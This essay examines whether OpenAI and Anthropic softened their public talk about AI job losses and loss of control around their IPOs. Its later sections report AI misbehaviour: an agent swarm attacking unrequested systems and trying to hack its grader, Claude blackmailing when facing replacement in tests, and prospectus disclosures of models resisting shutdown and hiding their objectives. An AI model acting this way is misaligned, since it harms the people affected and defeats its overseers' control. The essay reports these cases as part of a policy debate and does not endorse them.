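In October 2024 OpenAI appointed its first chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, to lead research to understand AI's economic effects and "make sure its benefits are widely distributed" (OpenAI, 2024). The second task is closer to policy than to research. Fortune (2024) reported that in the same week Miles Brundage, who was leaving the company, said it was disbanding his AGI Readiness team and that the team's economists would move under Chatterji.

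Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025. WIRED later reported, citing four sources, that at least two members of the economic research team had quit because the company had become guarded about publishing research on AI's harm to the economy. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarise WIRED's account. In an internal farewell message, Cunningham described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. His profile at METR, the research organisation he joined, lists his work on OpenAI's economic research team but not his reason for leaving.

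Kwon replied soon afterwards in a Slack message that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects". He did not object to talking about those subjects, but he argued that because OpenAI was the leading company putting AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". OpenAI's spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, also defended the company's research.

Kwon has a point that a company whose products may eliminate jobs ought to do more than measure the losses. But this is a poor answer to a researcher who complains about limits on publishing, because OpenAI can publish a finding and still work on a remedy. He also tied what OpenAI should publish to its position in the industry, which a university economist would not have to consider.

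The quoted parts of Kwon's message do not mention customers, investors or a share sale. Landymore himself infers a commercial motive, arguing that OpenAI's huge investments and contracts gave it "billions of reasons" to hold back findings that might shake public confidence. That motive is plausible, and the dispute took place as OpenAI was completing its conversion, but this does not show what Kwon or anyone else was thinking.

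WIRED's sources may also have described only part of the team's work. Landymore is suspicious of a September 2025 report, led by Chatterji, which presented people's use of ChatGPT as proof of its economic value. According to METR, Cunningham co-authored OpenAI research on how people use ChatGPT, which was probably the same work. If so, he was willing to co-author findings favorable to the company, and he objected to what it left out.

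Of these cases, this dispute comes closest to an executive telling staff what to emphasise, but it was about jobs. Job losses could bring new taxes or rules within a few years and embarrass customers who use AI to cut staff, so OpenAI had a more immediate commercial reason to worry about research on unemployment than about warnings of extinction. It may have restricted the research but not the warnings.

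### The 20% computing pledge

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a much wider investigation of Altman in the New Yorker in April 2026. The article ran to 16,000 words, according to *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a podcast episode about it. The reporters interviewed more than 100 people and spoke to Altman many times. They also obtained memos compiled by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and over 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei kept while working there, according to Tech Brew.

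Sutskever had voted to fire Altman, and Amodei now runs OpenAI's main competitor, so neither is a neutral witness. But Amodei wrote his notes before he founded Anthropic, which makes them better evidence than his memories would be today. The reporters were also willing to reject what Altman's enemies told them. In WNYC Studios' interview *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said they had spent months investigating lurid claims that rivals were spreading about Altman's private life, and had found no evidence for the most serious ones.

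In July 2023, two months after the extinction statement, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control superintelligence. The company admitted that it had no way to prevent such a system from "going rogue". It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means the specialised chips, and the time on them, that researchers need to train and test models.

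Farrow and Marantz reported that the team received only 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. In May 2024, days after OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people, Kahn cited half a dozen sources who said that its allocation never came close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The team published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a lack of computing power limited its work on more ambitious ideas.

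The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years with most of the total in the fourth. If Farrow and Marantz's percentages, like the promise, are based on the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the company was on schedule under the third reading when it disbanded the team. But probably few people understood the promise that way when the company announced it.

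OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman wrote on X in August 2024 that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing to safety efforts "across the entire company". The 2023 announcement said that many teams would contribute, but it described the goal as superintelligence alignment. If all safety work counts, including stopping today's ChatGPT from giving dangerous medical advice, OpenAI could meet the target without doing much about loss of control. It has until July 2027, when the four years end.

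This is the clearest evidence that OpenAI cut back something directly related to loss of control. The commercial reason was obvious, since a chip running an alignment experiment cannot train or run a product at the same time. Leike said when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left a month earlier, told Fortune (2024) that of some 30 people working on AGI safety, only about 16 remained, and that the others had left one by one as the company turned towards products.

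But office politics may explain part of the chip shortage. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis of November 2023. Sutskever, who had helped fire Altman, stopped working at OpenAI, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

The unmet pledge also casts doubt on OpenAI's loud warnings of 2023, because the promise of a fifth of its computing had seemed to prove that it meant them. If the team received a tenth of that amount or less, OpenAI gave up far less computing to address the danger than it appeared to. Altman's earlier statements would then be a poor measure of how much the company was prepared to do, and his tone may later have changed more than OpenAI's priorities did.

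Amodei's notes describe an earlier case in which a commercial deal weakened a safety promise. When Microsoft invested in 2019, his main safety demand was the Charter promise to help a safer project close to AGI instead of competing with it. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had received a veto over any merger with such a project. OpenAI could still quote the promise in public, but Microsoft could now prevent the company from acting on it.

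### What Altman told researchers and investors

Farrow and Marantz found that fear of AI helped Altman recruit researchers. In the WNYC interview, Marantz said that the researchers most capable of building advanced AI were also among the most frightened of it. Many people told the reporters that Altman had approached these researchers by saying he was as scared as they were. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, might not match Google's pay, but it could offer them a chance to work for the "good guys". Sutskever turned down $6 million a year from Google to join.

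After the board fired him, Altman asked investors to help him return. Farrow said that he and Marantz had learned what happened in those meetings, and that Altman had presented the board's reasons as insubstantial. Farrow's interpretation was that Altman, in making his case, had also spread a broader argument that this kind of concern for safety no longer had a place in a race with so much money at stake. In the interview, Farrow did not quote Altman telling an investor that loss of control was unlikely.

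Overall, Farrow concluded that Altman "very often wants what you want in this moment". Most of the people the reporters interviewed had found they could not rely on what he told them. Altman accepted part of the criticism. Farrow said Altman described himself as a people pleaser and talked about changing over time. According to Tech Brew, Altman also told the magazine that his "vibes" differed from much of traditional AI safety, but that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

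In Farrell and Gibbons's model, one public statement has to suit every listener. An executive speaking privately can avoid this problem by telling a frightened researcher and an impatient investor different things that each finds agreeable, at least until the two discuss what they heard. Marantz also saw the change in Altman's public writing, contrasting his older blog posts about AI wiping out humanity with recent ones about curing cancer.

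Altman's habit of agreeing with his listeners fits the political explanation as well as the commercial one. Biden administration officials told the reporters that he had often visited the White House and urged them to regulate AI more heavily. He changed his position when Donald Trump returned to office and the new administration wanted to build faster. Farrow said that safety had "fallen out of favor" in both Silicon Valley and Washington. If Altman adapts to his listeners, his softer tone could be meant for customers, investors, the president or all of them.

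By 2026 the change had apparently spread beyond Altman. When the New Yorker asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction, an OpenAI representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may simply not have known the term, but in 2023 OpenAI had announced a team for this work and warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

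### No known order to stop warnings about loss of control

None of the documents described here contains an order to an executive to stop talking about loss of control, or records Altman deciding to stop because of a customer, an investor or a share price. Such a document may still exist. A magazine article can quote only a little of several hundred pages, and lawsuits against OpenAI could bring out more. Farrow and Marantz said they had found no single smoking gun, only a long series of smaller incidents.

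Hardly anyone at OpenAI was in a position to give Altman an order, so we can learn little about him from the absence of one. Dresser, an executive, sent her memo on the company's "positive message" to her staff. Evidence about Altman's own choices would more likely be in his drafts, or in messages to the people who advise him on speeches and essays.

Before OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, he berated one of its members, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised the company, according to Fortune. His reported complaint was about the criticism of OpenAI, and he could have made the same complaint about a paper on another subject, such as privacy.

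Brundage's experience is more relevant to the risk of losing control of AI. Landymore notes that after leaving OpenAI in October 2024, Brundage complained that it had become "hard" to publish on all the topics that mattered to him, though he did not blame a customer or an investor. His team had studied how well OpenAI and the rest of the world could handle increasingly powerful AI, so the limits on publishing may well have affected research on loss of control.

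Brundage wrote in his farewell essay, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI developer was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, they privately accepted a more worrying view than Altman had given the public a month earlier in "The Intelligence Age". This is some evidence against the idea that Altman's tone softened because he had stopped worrying. But Altman could have agreed that OpenAI was not ready in 2024 and still have expected it to be ready in time.

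## Spring 2026: calls for calmer talk and retracted job-loss forecasts

By spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to worry about the wider public as well as their customers and investors. In an NBC News poll, only 26% of US voters had a positive view of AI and 46% had a negative one (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*). Both companies hoped to hold an IPO, a first sale of shares to the general public, within the year. The people who disliked AI therefore included voters who could push for regulation and savers whose money might be invested in the companies' shares.

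Between April and June, executives at both companies softened their forecasts of job losses, and OpenAI's executives also asked for calmer talk about AI. Several reporters linked the change to the upcoming share sales. But in June both companies published papers that warned of losing control of AI and supported a way to slow its development.

### A talk show, a firebomb and a plea for calm

On 2 April OpenAI bought TBPN, a live online talk show about the technology industry that runs three hours every weekday. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, told staff that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us" and that the company had a duty to help create a constructive conversation about AI. OpenAI (2026) said the hosts would still choose their guests and make their own editorial decisions, but that the show would report to Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer,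 and that Simo wanted to use the hosts' marketing skills outside the programme. Altman wrote that he did not expect the hosts to "go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026).

Oreskovic (2026) makes the case for a link with the IPO in *With an IPO on the horizon, OpenAI needs to own the narrative*, arguing that a company planning to go public that year needed to repair its image quickly. Google and Anthropic were taking OpenAI's customers, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had left OpenAI "looking like the bad guy". Demand for OpenAI's privately traded shares was also reportedly weakening that week. The *Financial Times* put the price of the show in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a small sum for a company that had just raised $122 billion.

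Oreskovic cited nobody at OpenAI for this motive, but the choice of programme gives it some support. TBPN's viewers are largely people who build technology companies or follow them closely. Such an audience would probably suit a company trying to impress people with opinions about technology shares better than one trying to calm frightened voters. But buying the talk show does not reveal what, if anything, OpenAI wanted its hosts to say about catastrophic risk.

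Early on 10 April, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and then threatened people at OpenAI's headquarters. The suspect had recently written that he feared AI would "lead to human extinction", according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026). A few days earlier, someone had fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre, and had left a note reading "no data centers".

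Altman responded that afternoon, in the same week as the New Yorker's investigation of him. He called the public's fear of AI justified, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" while they debated it. He also wrote that he welcomed good-faith criticism and that the democratic process had to remain more powerful than companies.

In Platformer, Casey Newton questioned what de-escalation could mean when the executives still expected such powerful AI within a few years. He argued that they had described it in existential terms for a decade and that the public had come to believe them. He also thought Altman's appeal to democracy was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's lobbying against a California safety bill and for a weaker AI Act in the European Union. Newton's complaint about the lobbying is fair, but Altman had asked for calm within hours of an attack on his family's home,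 and the attack was reason enough to do so, regardless of what he had written in 2015.

Lehane went further the following week, telling the *San Francisco Standard* that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He criticised both the "doomers" and the people who promise everyone a beachside home and time to paint watercolours. He said AI companies needed to explain much better why the technology would be good for people and their families.

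Lehane's remarks came days after Denise Dresser's memo told OpenAI's staff that their "positive message" would win. Both senior executives were recommending a more cheerful tone, Dresser to beat Anthropic and Lehane to calm the public. Angelo set Lehane's comments beside forecasts of mass job losses from Amodei and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, although Lehane named neither man in the quoted remarks.

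### The old job forecasts and the new ones

Amodei made his best-known forecast to Axios in May 2025, when he also told AI companies and governments to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. Fortune (2025) reports Altman's remarks from June 2025, and *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers both those remarks and his retraction. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the fullest sequence of Amodei's later statements.

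| Date | Speaker | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Amodei | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years |
| June 2025 | Altman | AI can already do an entry-level employee's tasks; "a lot of jobs will go away", but people will find new things to do |
| January 2026 | Amodei | AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" and could create a lasting underclass of unemployed or badly paid people |
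| 5 May 2026 | Amodei | If AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive |
| 26 May 2026 | Altman | He was "pretty wrong" and had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by now |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Large and lasting job losses may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" |

Altman retracted less than the headlines suggested. In the 2025 remarks that Rogelberg quotes, he was already confident that people would find new work and did not predict permanent mass unemployment. He now admitted that he had been wrong about how quickly jobs would be lost. He told Matt Comyn, the chief executive of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, that he was "delighted to be wrong", but he defended having raised the risk and said that "it still may" happen.

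He gave two reasons. The job losses he expected had not occurred, and an experiment had changed his mind about what people would hand over to a machine. He had let AI answer his Slack messages and emails, but then went back to answering them himself because "we really do care about our interactions with people". The first reason is much stronger, because a chief executive's experience with his own correspondence is poor evidence of whether a bank still needs junior analysts.

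Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI's 13-page paper "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" had taken a more dramatic view, calling for rethinking everything from the tax system to the length of the workday (Goldman, 2026). But the paper was about preparing for superintelligence, and Altman was talking about what existing AI had done so far, so he could consistently hold both views.

Amodei did not say he had been wrong when he appeared on stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic event in New York. He used Amdahl's law and the Jevons paradox, which Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. Amdahl's law, from computer science, holds that the slowest part of a system limits its overall speed. The Jevons paradox is named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain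 to burn more coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power.

Amodei's figure of ten follows from Amdahl's law. If AI does 90% of a task almost instantly, a person can do ten tasks in the time one used to take. Whether the person keeps the job depends on whether anyone wants ten times as many tasks done, so Amodei's argument also relies on the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases demand.

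A simple calculation shows how much depends on demand. Suppose the price of the work falls to a tenth, in line with the labour it takes, and let ε be the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. Demand then grows by a factor of 10^ε. Each worker does ten times as much, so the number of workers needed changes by a factor of

10^ε ÷ 10 = 10^(ε − 1).

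Employment stays the same if ε is 1 and roughly triples if ε is 1.5. If ε is 0.5, it falls to about 32% of its original level, and about two-thirds of the workers have to find other work. Households will not need ten times as many tax returns when accountants become cheaper, though companies may well want ten times as much software. Amodei's reassuring arithmetic is therefore compatible with severe job losses in some professions.

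He seemed to know this, because he said at the same event that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy and cause a "big disruption". New uses for cheap work take time to develop, and workers need time to retrain. He also said that companies could either do the same work with fewer people or do more with the people they had. He and Dimon both supported some form of help with lost wages and government-funded retraining.

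### Did the coming IPOs cause the retreat?

The timing looks suspicious. Amodei spoke on 5 May and Altman on 26 May. Within about two weeks of Altman's interview, both companies had filed confidentially for an IPO, which lets the regulator review a draft prospectus before the public sees it. Rogelberg mentioned the share sales in her headline and reported that each company expected a valuation of around $1 trillion, but she quoted no one who said the plans influenced either man.

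Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* also pointed to the timing, but noted that consumers' hatred of AI was surging. Steve Dowling, who co-hosts a podcast about corporate communication, told Axios that executives' talk was "part fundraising" and probably a little ego. The article sensibly advises readers to consider when executives make predictions as well as what they predict, but both companies were nearly always raising money.

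The IPO explanation also depends on what future shareholders would want to hear. A forecast that AI will take over half of junior office work also implies enormous sales for AI companies, because employers would be paying them for work that people do now. Angelo suggested that such statements may have helped justify the companies' valuations. On that view, it was awkward for Altman to admit before a listing that AI had replaced fewer workers than he expected.

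Shareholders might still prefer the softer version if they fear that mass unemployment would bring new taxes or restrictive laws. None of these reporters had evidence from investors showing which consideration matters more.

Amodei's statements in June are a bigger problem for the explanation. While Anthropic's IPO application was in progress, he again warned of large and lasting job losses, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. If he had softened his forecast for the sake of the IPO, we would expect him to have kept quiet at least until the shares were sold.

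Pressure from customers seems to explain the May remarks better than pressure from shareholders does. Altman and Amodei both made their softer comments in conversation with the head of a large bank. Anthropic used Amodei's event, "Briefing: Financial Services", to launch a set of AI agents for financial work (Fortune, 2026). A year earlier, Amodei had named finance among the professions that might lose jobs on a large scale. A banker deciding whether to buy those agents would surely rather hear that they will make staff ten times as productive.

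This is only an inference from who attended, and Amodei weakened the sales pitch somewhat by bringing up disruption himself. Lichtenberg, who was at the event, suggested that either new evidence had changed Amodei's mind or the "bloodbath" framing had become too damaging socially and politically while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. He didn't mention customers or an IPO.

### Violence, polls and the labour market

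Fear of violence explains Altman's plea for calm and probably much of what Lehane said a week later, but it cannot explain the purchase of the talk show, which came eight days before the attack. It also doesn't explain why executives retracted forecasts about jobs. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had written about extinction, so executives worried about provoking someone like him had more reason to stop discussing extinction than job losses.

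Public opinion is a more convincing cause, partly because Lehane himself described worrying about it. In an interview on 12 May for Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026), he argued that bad politics could crush AI companies unless they found ways to share the wealth they created. He compared this to Alaska paying its residents a share of its oil and gas revenue. Lehane was responsible for OpenAI's relations with governments and now also for its talk show, so his fears are better evidence of the company's thinking than a coincidence of dates.

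His comments also make it harder to separate public backlash from commercial pressure. Voters can cost an AI company money by electing people who tax it or block its data centres, and the interview presented light regulation and government contracts as things the companies need. A company that softens its forecasts to please voters may therefore also be protecting its revenue. But that is a different claim from saying it softened them to sell shares in June.

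The evidence on jobs gave both executives an honest reason to reconsider. In February 2026, the National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of 6,000 chief executives and other managers. About two-thirds used AI, but the vast majority had seen little effect from it on their operations. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, similarly found in July that unemployment had not worsened among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates, compared with people in less exposed jobs.

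McCrory did find weaker hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI, the group Amodei had worried about most. Technology companies had also announced more than 115,000 layoffs by late May, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Meta, Amazon and Snap were among those that partly blamed AI. Companies have an incentive to blame AI, since investors like to hear that a layoff results from progress. Still, these figures are a reason not to treat the original warnings as foolish.

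This evidence counts more against Altman's forecast than Amodei's. Altman had expected more entry-level jobs to be gone by May 2026, so his admission was accurate. Amodei had given a range of one to five years from May 2025. The lack of a clear effect after one year could make the short end of that range look wrong, but not the whole forecast, which runs until May 2030.

Changed evidence therefore explains Altman's retreat fairly well but Amodei's poorly. Amodei had called AI a general substitute for human labour in January. The job figures did not change dramatically between then and May, and they do not explain why he became gloomier again in June. He may have held roughly the same mixed view throughout and stressed whichever half suited the occasion.

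### The June papers on slowing AI down

While the executives were revising what they said about jobs, their companies were writing more explicitly about the risk of losing control of AI, in an OpenAI policy blueprint (2 June), an Anthropic paper (4 June) and an OpenAI company plan (8 June). Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that in the same two weeks both companies released their most powerful models yet, offered free tools to attract software developers and filed to go public.

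All three documents deal with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. If people no longer direct each step, small faults in one model could carry over into the next and grow.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) listed "loss-of-control scenarios that could result in catastrophic outcomes" among the risks a federal law should address. Under the proposal, developers of the most capable models would have to test for loss of control and misalignment, publish their safety plans and hire an outside auditor every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, would eventually examine each of these models before its public release.

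But the blueprint let that body only recommend changes, not stop a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The federal law would also override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI wrote that democratic processes, not any single laboratory or company, should decide the speed of AI development, but it did not propose that anyone slow it down.

OpenAI had obvious political reasons to publish the blueprint when it did, even if it had never planned to sell shares. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that the blueprint appeared a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. A draft federal AI bill was also circulating.

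Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the world would benefit from being able to "slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI, so that society and alignment research could catch up. They expected Anthropic to slow or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Such an agreement would have to include several well-funded laboratories in more than one country, each able to check that the others had stopped. It would also need rules on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company that cheats could take the lead. They promised research on verification and meetings with governments and other developers, but ruled out a pause by Anthropic alone because it would achieve much less.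 Anthropic had made a similar argument in February for dropping its pledge to pause.

Favaro and Clark also wrote that today's models are occasionally misaligned, and that these faults might become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors, "until we lose control of them". They thought models might instead become good enough at research to solve the alignment problem. Progress might also stall, though they considered that unlikely.

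In the third document, *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation to reduce catastrophic risk, with the ability to coordinate action "including slowing frontier development when needed". They wrote that automating everything would be "unfulfilling" and "dangerous". Yet their first goal for OpenAI was an automated AI researcher, and they thought AI might do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They argued that alignment work would need such help. OpenAI announced its confidential filing the same day and said a listing might "be a while" (*Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Entering Its Third Phase, Shares Plan*, 2026).

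Some observers suspected that these warnings were marketing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported the view that Anthropic was stirring up excitement before its share sale. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* covered other doubts about the paper.

Much of Anthropic's paper would please an investor. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a test of making a small AI training program run faster, Claude's average speedup had risen from about 3 times to about 52 times in under a year. But Favaro and Clark warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity, a caveat that people usually leave out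 of advertising.

Neither company gave up much. Each supported a slowdown that depended on governments or competitors, through arrangements that did not yet exist, and each kept releasing models. The papers are therefore weak evidence that either company would sacrifice revenue. They are much better evidence of what the companies were willing to say publicly, because both warned in writing, under their own names, about losing control of AI while they were applying to sell shares.

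### Why a job forecast may cost more

A forecast of job losses is more awkward for customers than a warning about superintelligence, which concerns systems that Anthropic has not built yet. When Amodei says that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, a bank's employees can reasonably ask why their employer is buying it. Managers also need those employees to use the new tools and show colleagues how, which people are reluctant to do if they think they are training their replacement.

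The two warnings also differ in what the seller would be blamed for. AI causes unemployment when it works as the seller promised, whereas loss of control would be a failure that a company can claim to be working hardest to prevent. Anthropic can sell Claude as a safer model, but it cannot easily sell one that does office work well without threatening office workers' jobs.

A forecast such as "within one to five years" can also turn out wrong, and reporters will notice, as Altman discovered. The June papers said that recursive self-improvement might come soon, but gave no date by which people would lose control. Leaving out the date is honest, because nobody knows it, but it also spares the company the embarrassment of a forecast that monthly employment reports could contradict.

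Job loss is familiar and personal to voters, and the remedies Amodei and Lehane discussed, from a universal basic income to sharing AI companies' wealth, would need money. AI companies are an obvious source. An international body that might one day slow AI development would cost OpenAI nothing in 2026. A company choosing which danger to discuss before an election or a share sale would therefore find it cheaper to discuss catastrophic risk than job loss.

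This argument has limits. In one survey cited by Platformer, a majority of voters already thought that AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would be mostly harmful, so warnings about future systems also carry political risk. And whatever harm Amodei's job forecasts were doing to Anthropic, he was evidently willing to risk it again by June.

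## Anthropic's stock-market listing and its warnings to investors

Anthropic sent a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 June 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Between those dates, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and the company told investors in writing that advanced AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If warnings about AI could hurt a planned share sale, Anthropic had good reason to stay quiet during this period.

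Amodei wrote his essays by choice, but US law gives any company that sells shares to the public strong reasons to list what could go wrong, so the prospectus is harder to interpret.

### The rules on prospectuses and publicity

A prospectus must describe the company's business, its finances and its material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. SEC staff read the drafts and ask for changes, but the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the document accurate or adequate, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

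Investors who lose money do much of the enforcing. The Securities Act of 1933 lets them sue if the prospectus misstated a material fact or left out one it should have included. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the executives who signed and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they can show they checked the facts with reasonable care.

Leaving out a warning can therefore cost a company much more than including an extra one usually does. Suppose an AI accident halved the value of the shares that Anthropic sold for $81.3 billion, and buyers won in court because the prospectus had not mentioned such accidents. They could recover up to about $41 billion. If Anthropic's lawyers put the chance of this at 1% (an invented figure), leaving out the warning would have an expected cost of about $410 million. Anthropic should include the warning unless it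 would lower the share price by more than 0.5%.

This reasoning applies to accidents after which people could still sue. Nobody could sue Anthropic after human extinction, so a warning about extinction protects the company only indirectly. Legislators who fear extinction may restrict AI, which would hurt shareholders even if the fear were groundless, so the fear itself is a material risk.

Companies preparing an IPO also face limits on publicity during a "quiet period". According to Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained* (2026), an article on a personal-finance blog, these limits are tightest before the public filing and end 25 days after the listing. Before the filing, a company may not offer its shares, and the SEC can treat publicity that raises interest in them as an offer. Anthropic announced its confidential draft in two paragraphs that gave no price or number of shares,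 and cited the SEC rule that permits such notices.

An executive who gives an interview during this period takes a risk whatever the tone. The SEC may see a sales pitch if the interview is more cheerful than the prospectus, and a shareholder's lawyer can later quote a more frightening one to show that the company knew more than it disclosed. In 2004, Google had to add an interview with its founders to its prospectus because *Playboy* had published it shortly before the company's IPO.

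A warning in the prospectus protects the company, but repeating it in an interview creates another statement the company has to defend. An executive who says less in public before an IPO may simply be following legal advice, even if no investor has complained.

### Amodei's September call for a slowdown

Anthropic's own staff spoke out about AI risk in early September. In a resignation post that drew more than 110 million views, Jacob Coxon accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing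 before the IPO.

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) listed mock risk factors, including a company's policy of letting employees post on social media, where they might "scare the hell out of everyone on a random Tuesday". The investor David Sacks, an ally of President Trump, was serious when he said the IPO "must be paused" until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). His demand failed, but it shows that frightening talk could threaten the share sale regardless of how investors reacted to it.

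Amodei published his own essay on 12 September, days after the resignation, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded their work.

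That incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments try to reach a global agreement. He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now supported one because current models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so an extra year or two could do a lot of good.

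Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, and that step costs it little revenue. Amodei argued that developers would keep their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown, since competitors would slow down too. TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) notes that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model a week after the essay.

Publishing the essay still carried a legal risk, because Anthropic was then in the strictest phase of the quiet period. One SEC rule protects statements that a company makes more than 30 days before its public filing, provided that they do not mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop them circulating further during those 30 days. Amodei published the essay 44 days before Anthropic filed, which fits the rule's timing, but it is unclear whether Anthropic relied on the rule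 or whether its lawyers changed anything in the essay. The lawyers may have worried less about the passage on rogue agents than about the opening, which sounds much more like a reason to buy shares. Amodei wrote there that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years.

He had other audiences that week besides future shareholders. A well-known employee had just quit over safety, a senior colleague had publicly supported that employee, and Anthropic recruits people partly on its reputation for caution. The company might have lost staff if he had said nothing. Even so, he was the chief executive of a company about to sell shares, and he asked for limits on how fast it could improve its product. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that executives stay silent when an IPO is approaching.

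### What the prospectus contains

Reuters obtained a draft of the prospectus in late September, and Anthropic filed the public version on 26 October. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full the sentence that attracted the most attention, which is more guarded than the headlines. In it, Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could pose catastrophic or existential risks without adequate safeguards, oversight and security, particularly if people misuse them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

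Anthropic told investors that its own models had shown "attempts to resist shutdown, conceal or manipulate information" and "behavior resembling blackmail" in tests. TechSpot connects this to experiments on Claude Opus 4, which in one simulation used blackmail 96% of the time when it faced replacement and had conflicting goals. Anthropic had designed the scenario to make the model choose between harmful behaviour and accepting failure or replacement. It later reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer used blackmail in those tests.

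Anthropic also warned that misaligned behaviour by Claude in its work inside the company could corrupt the training of later models or lead to "models operating outside of our intended controls", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research. The company also disclosed that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

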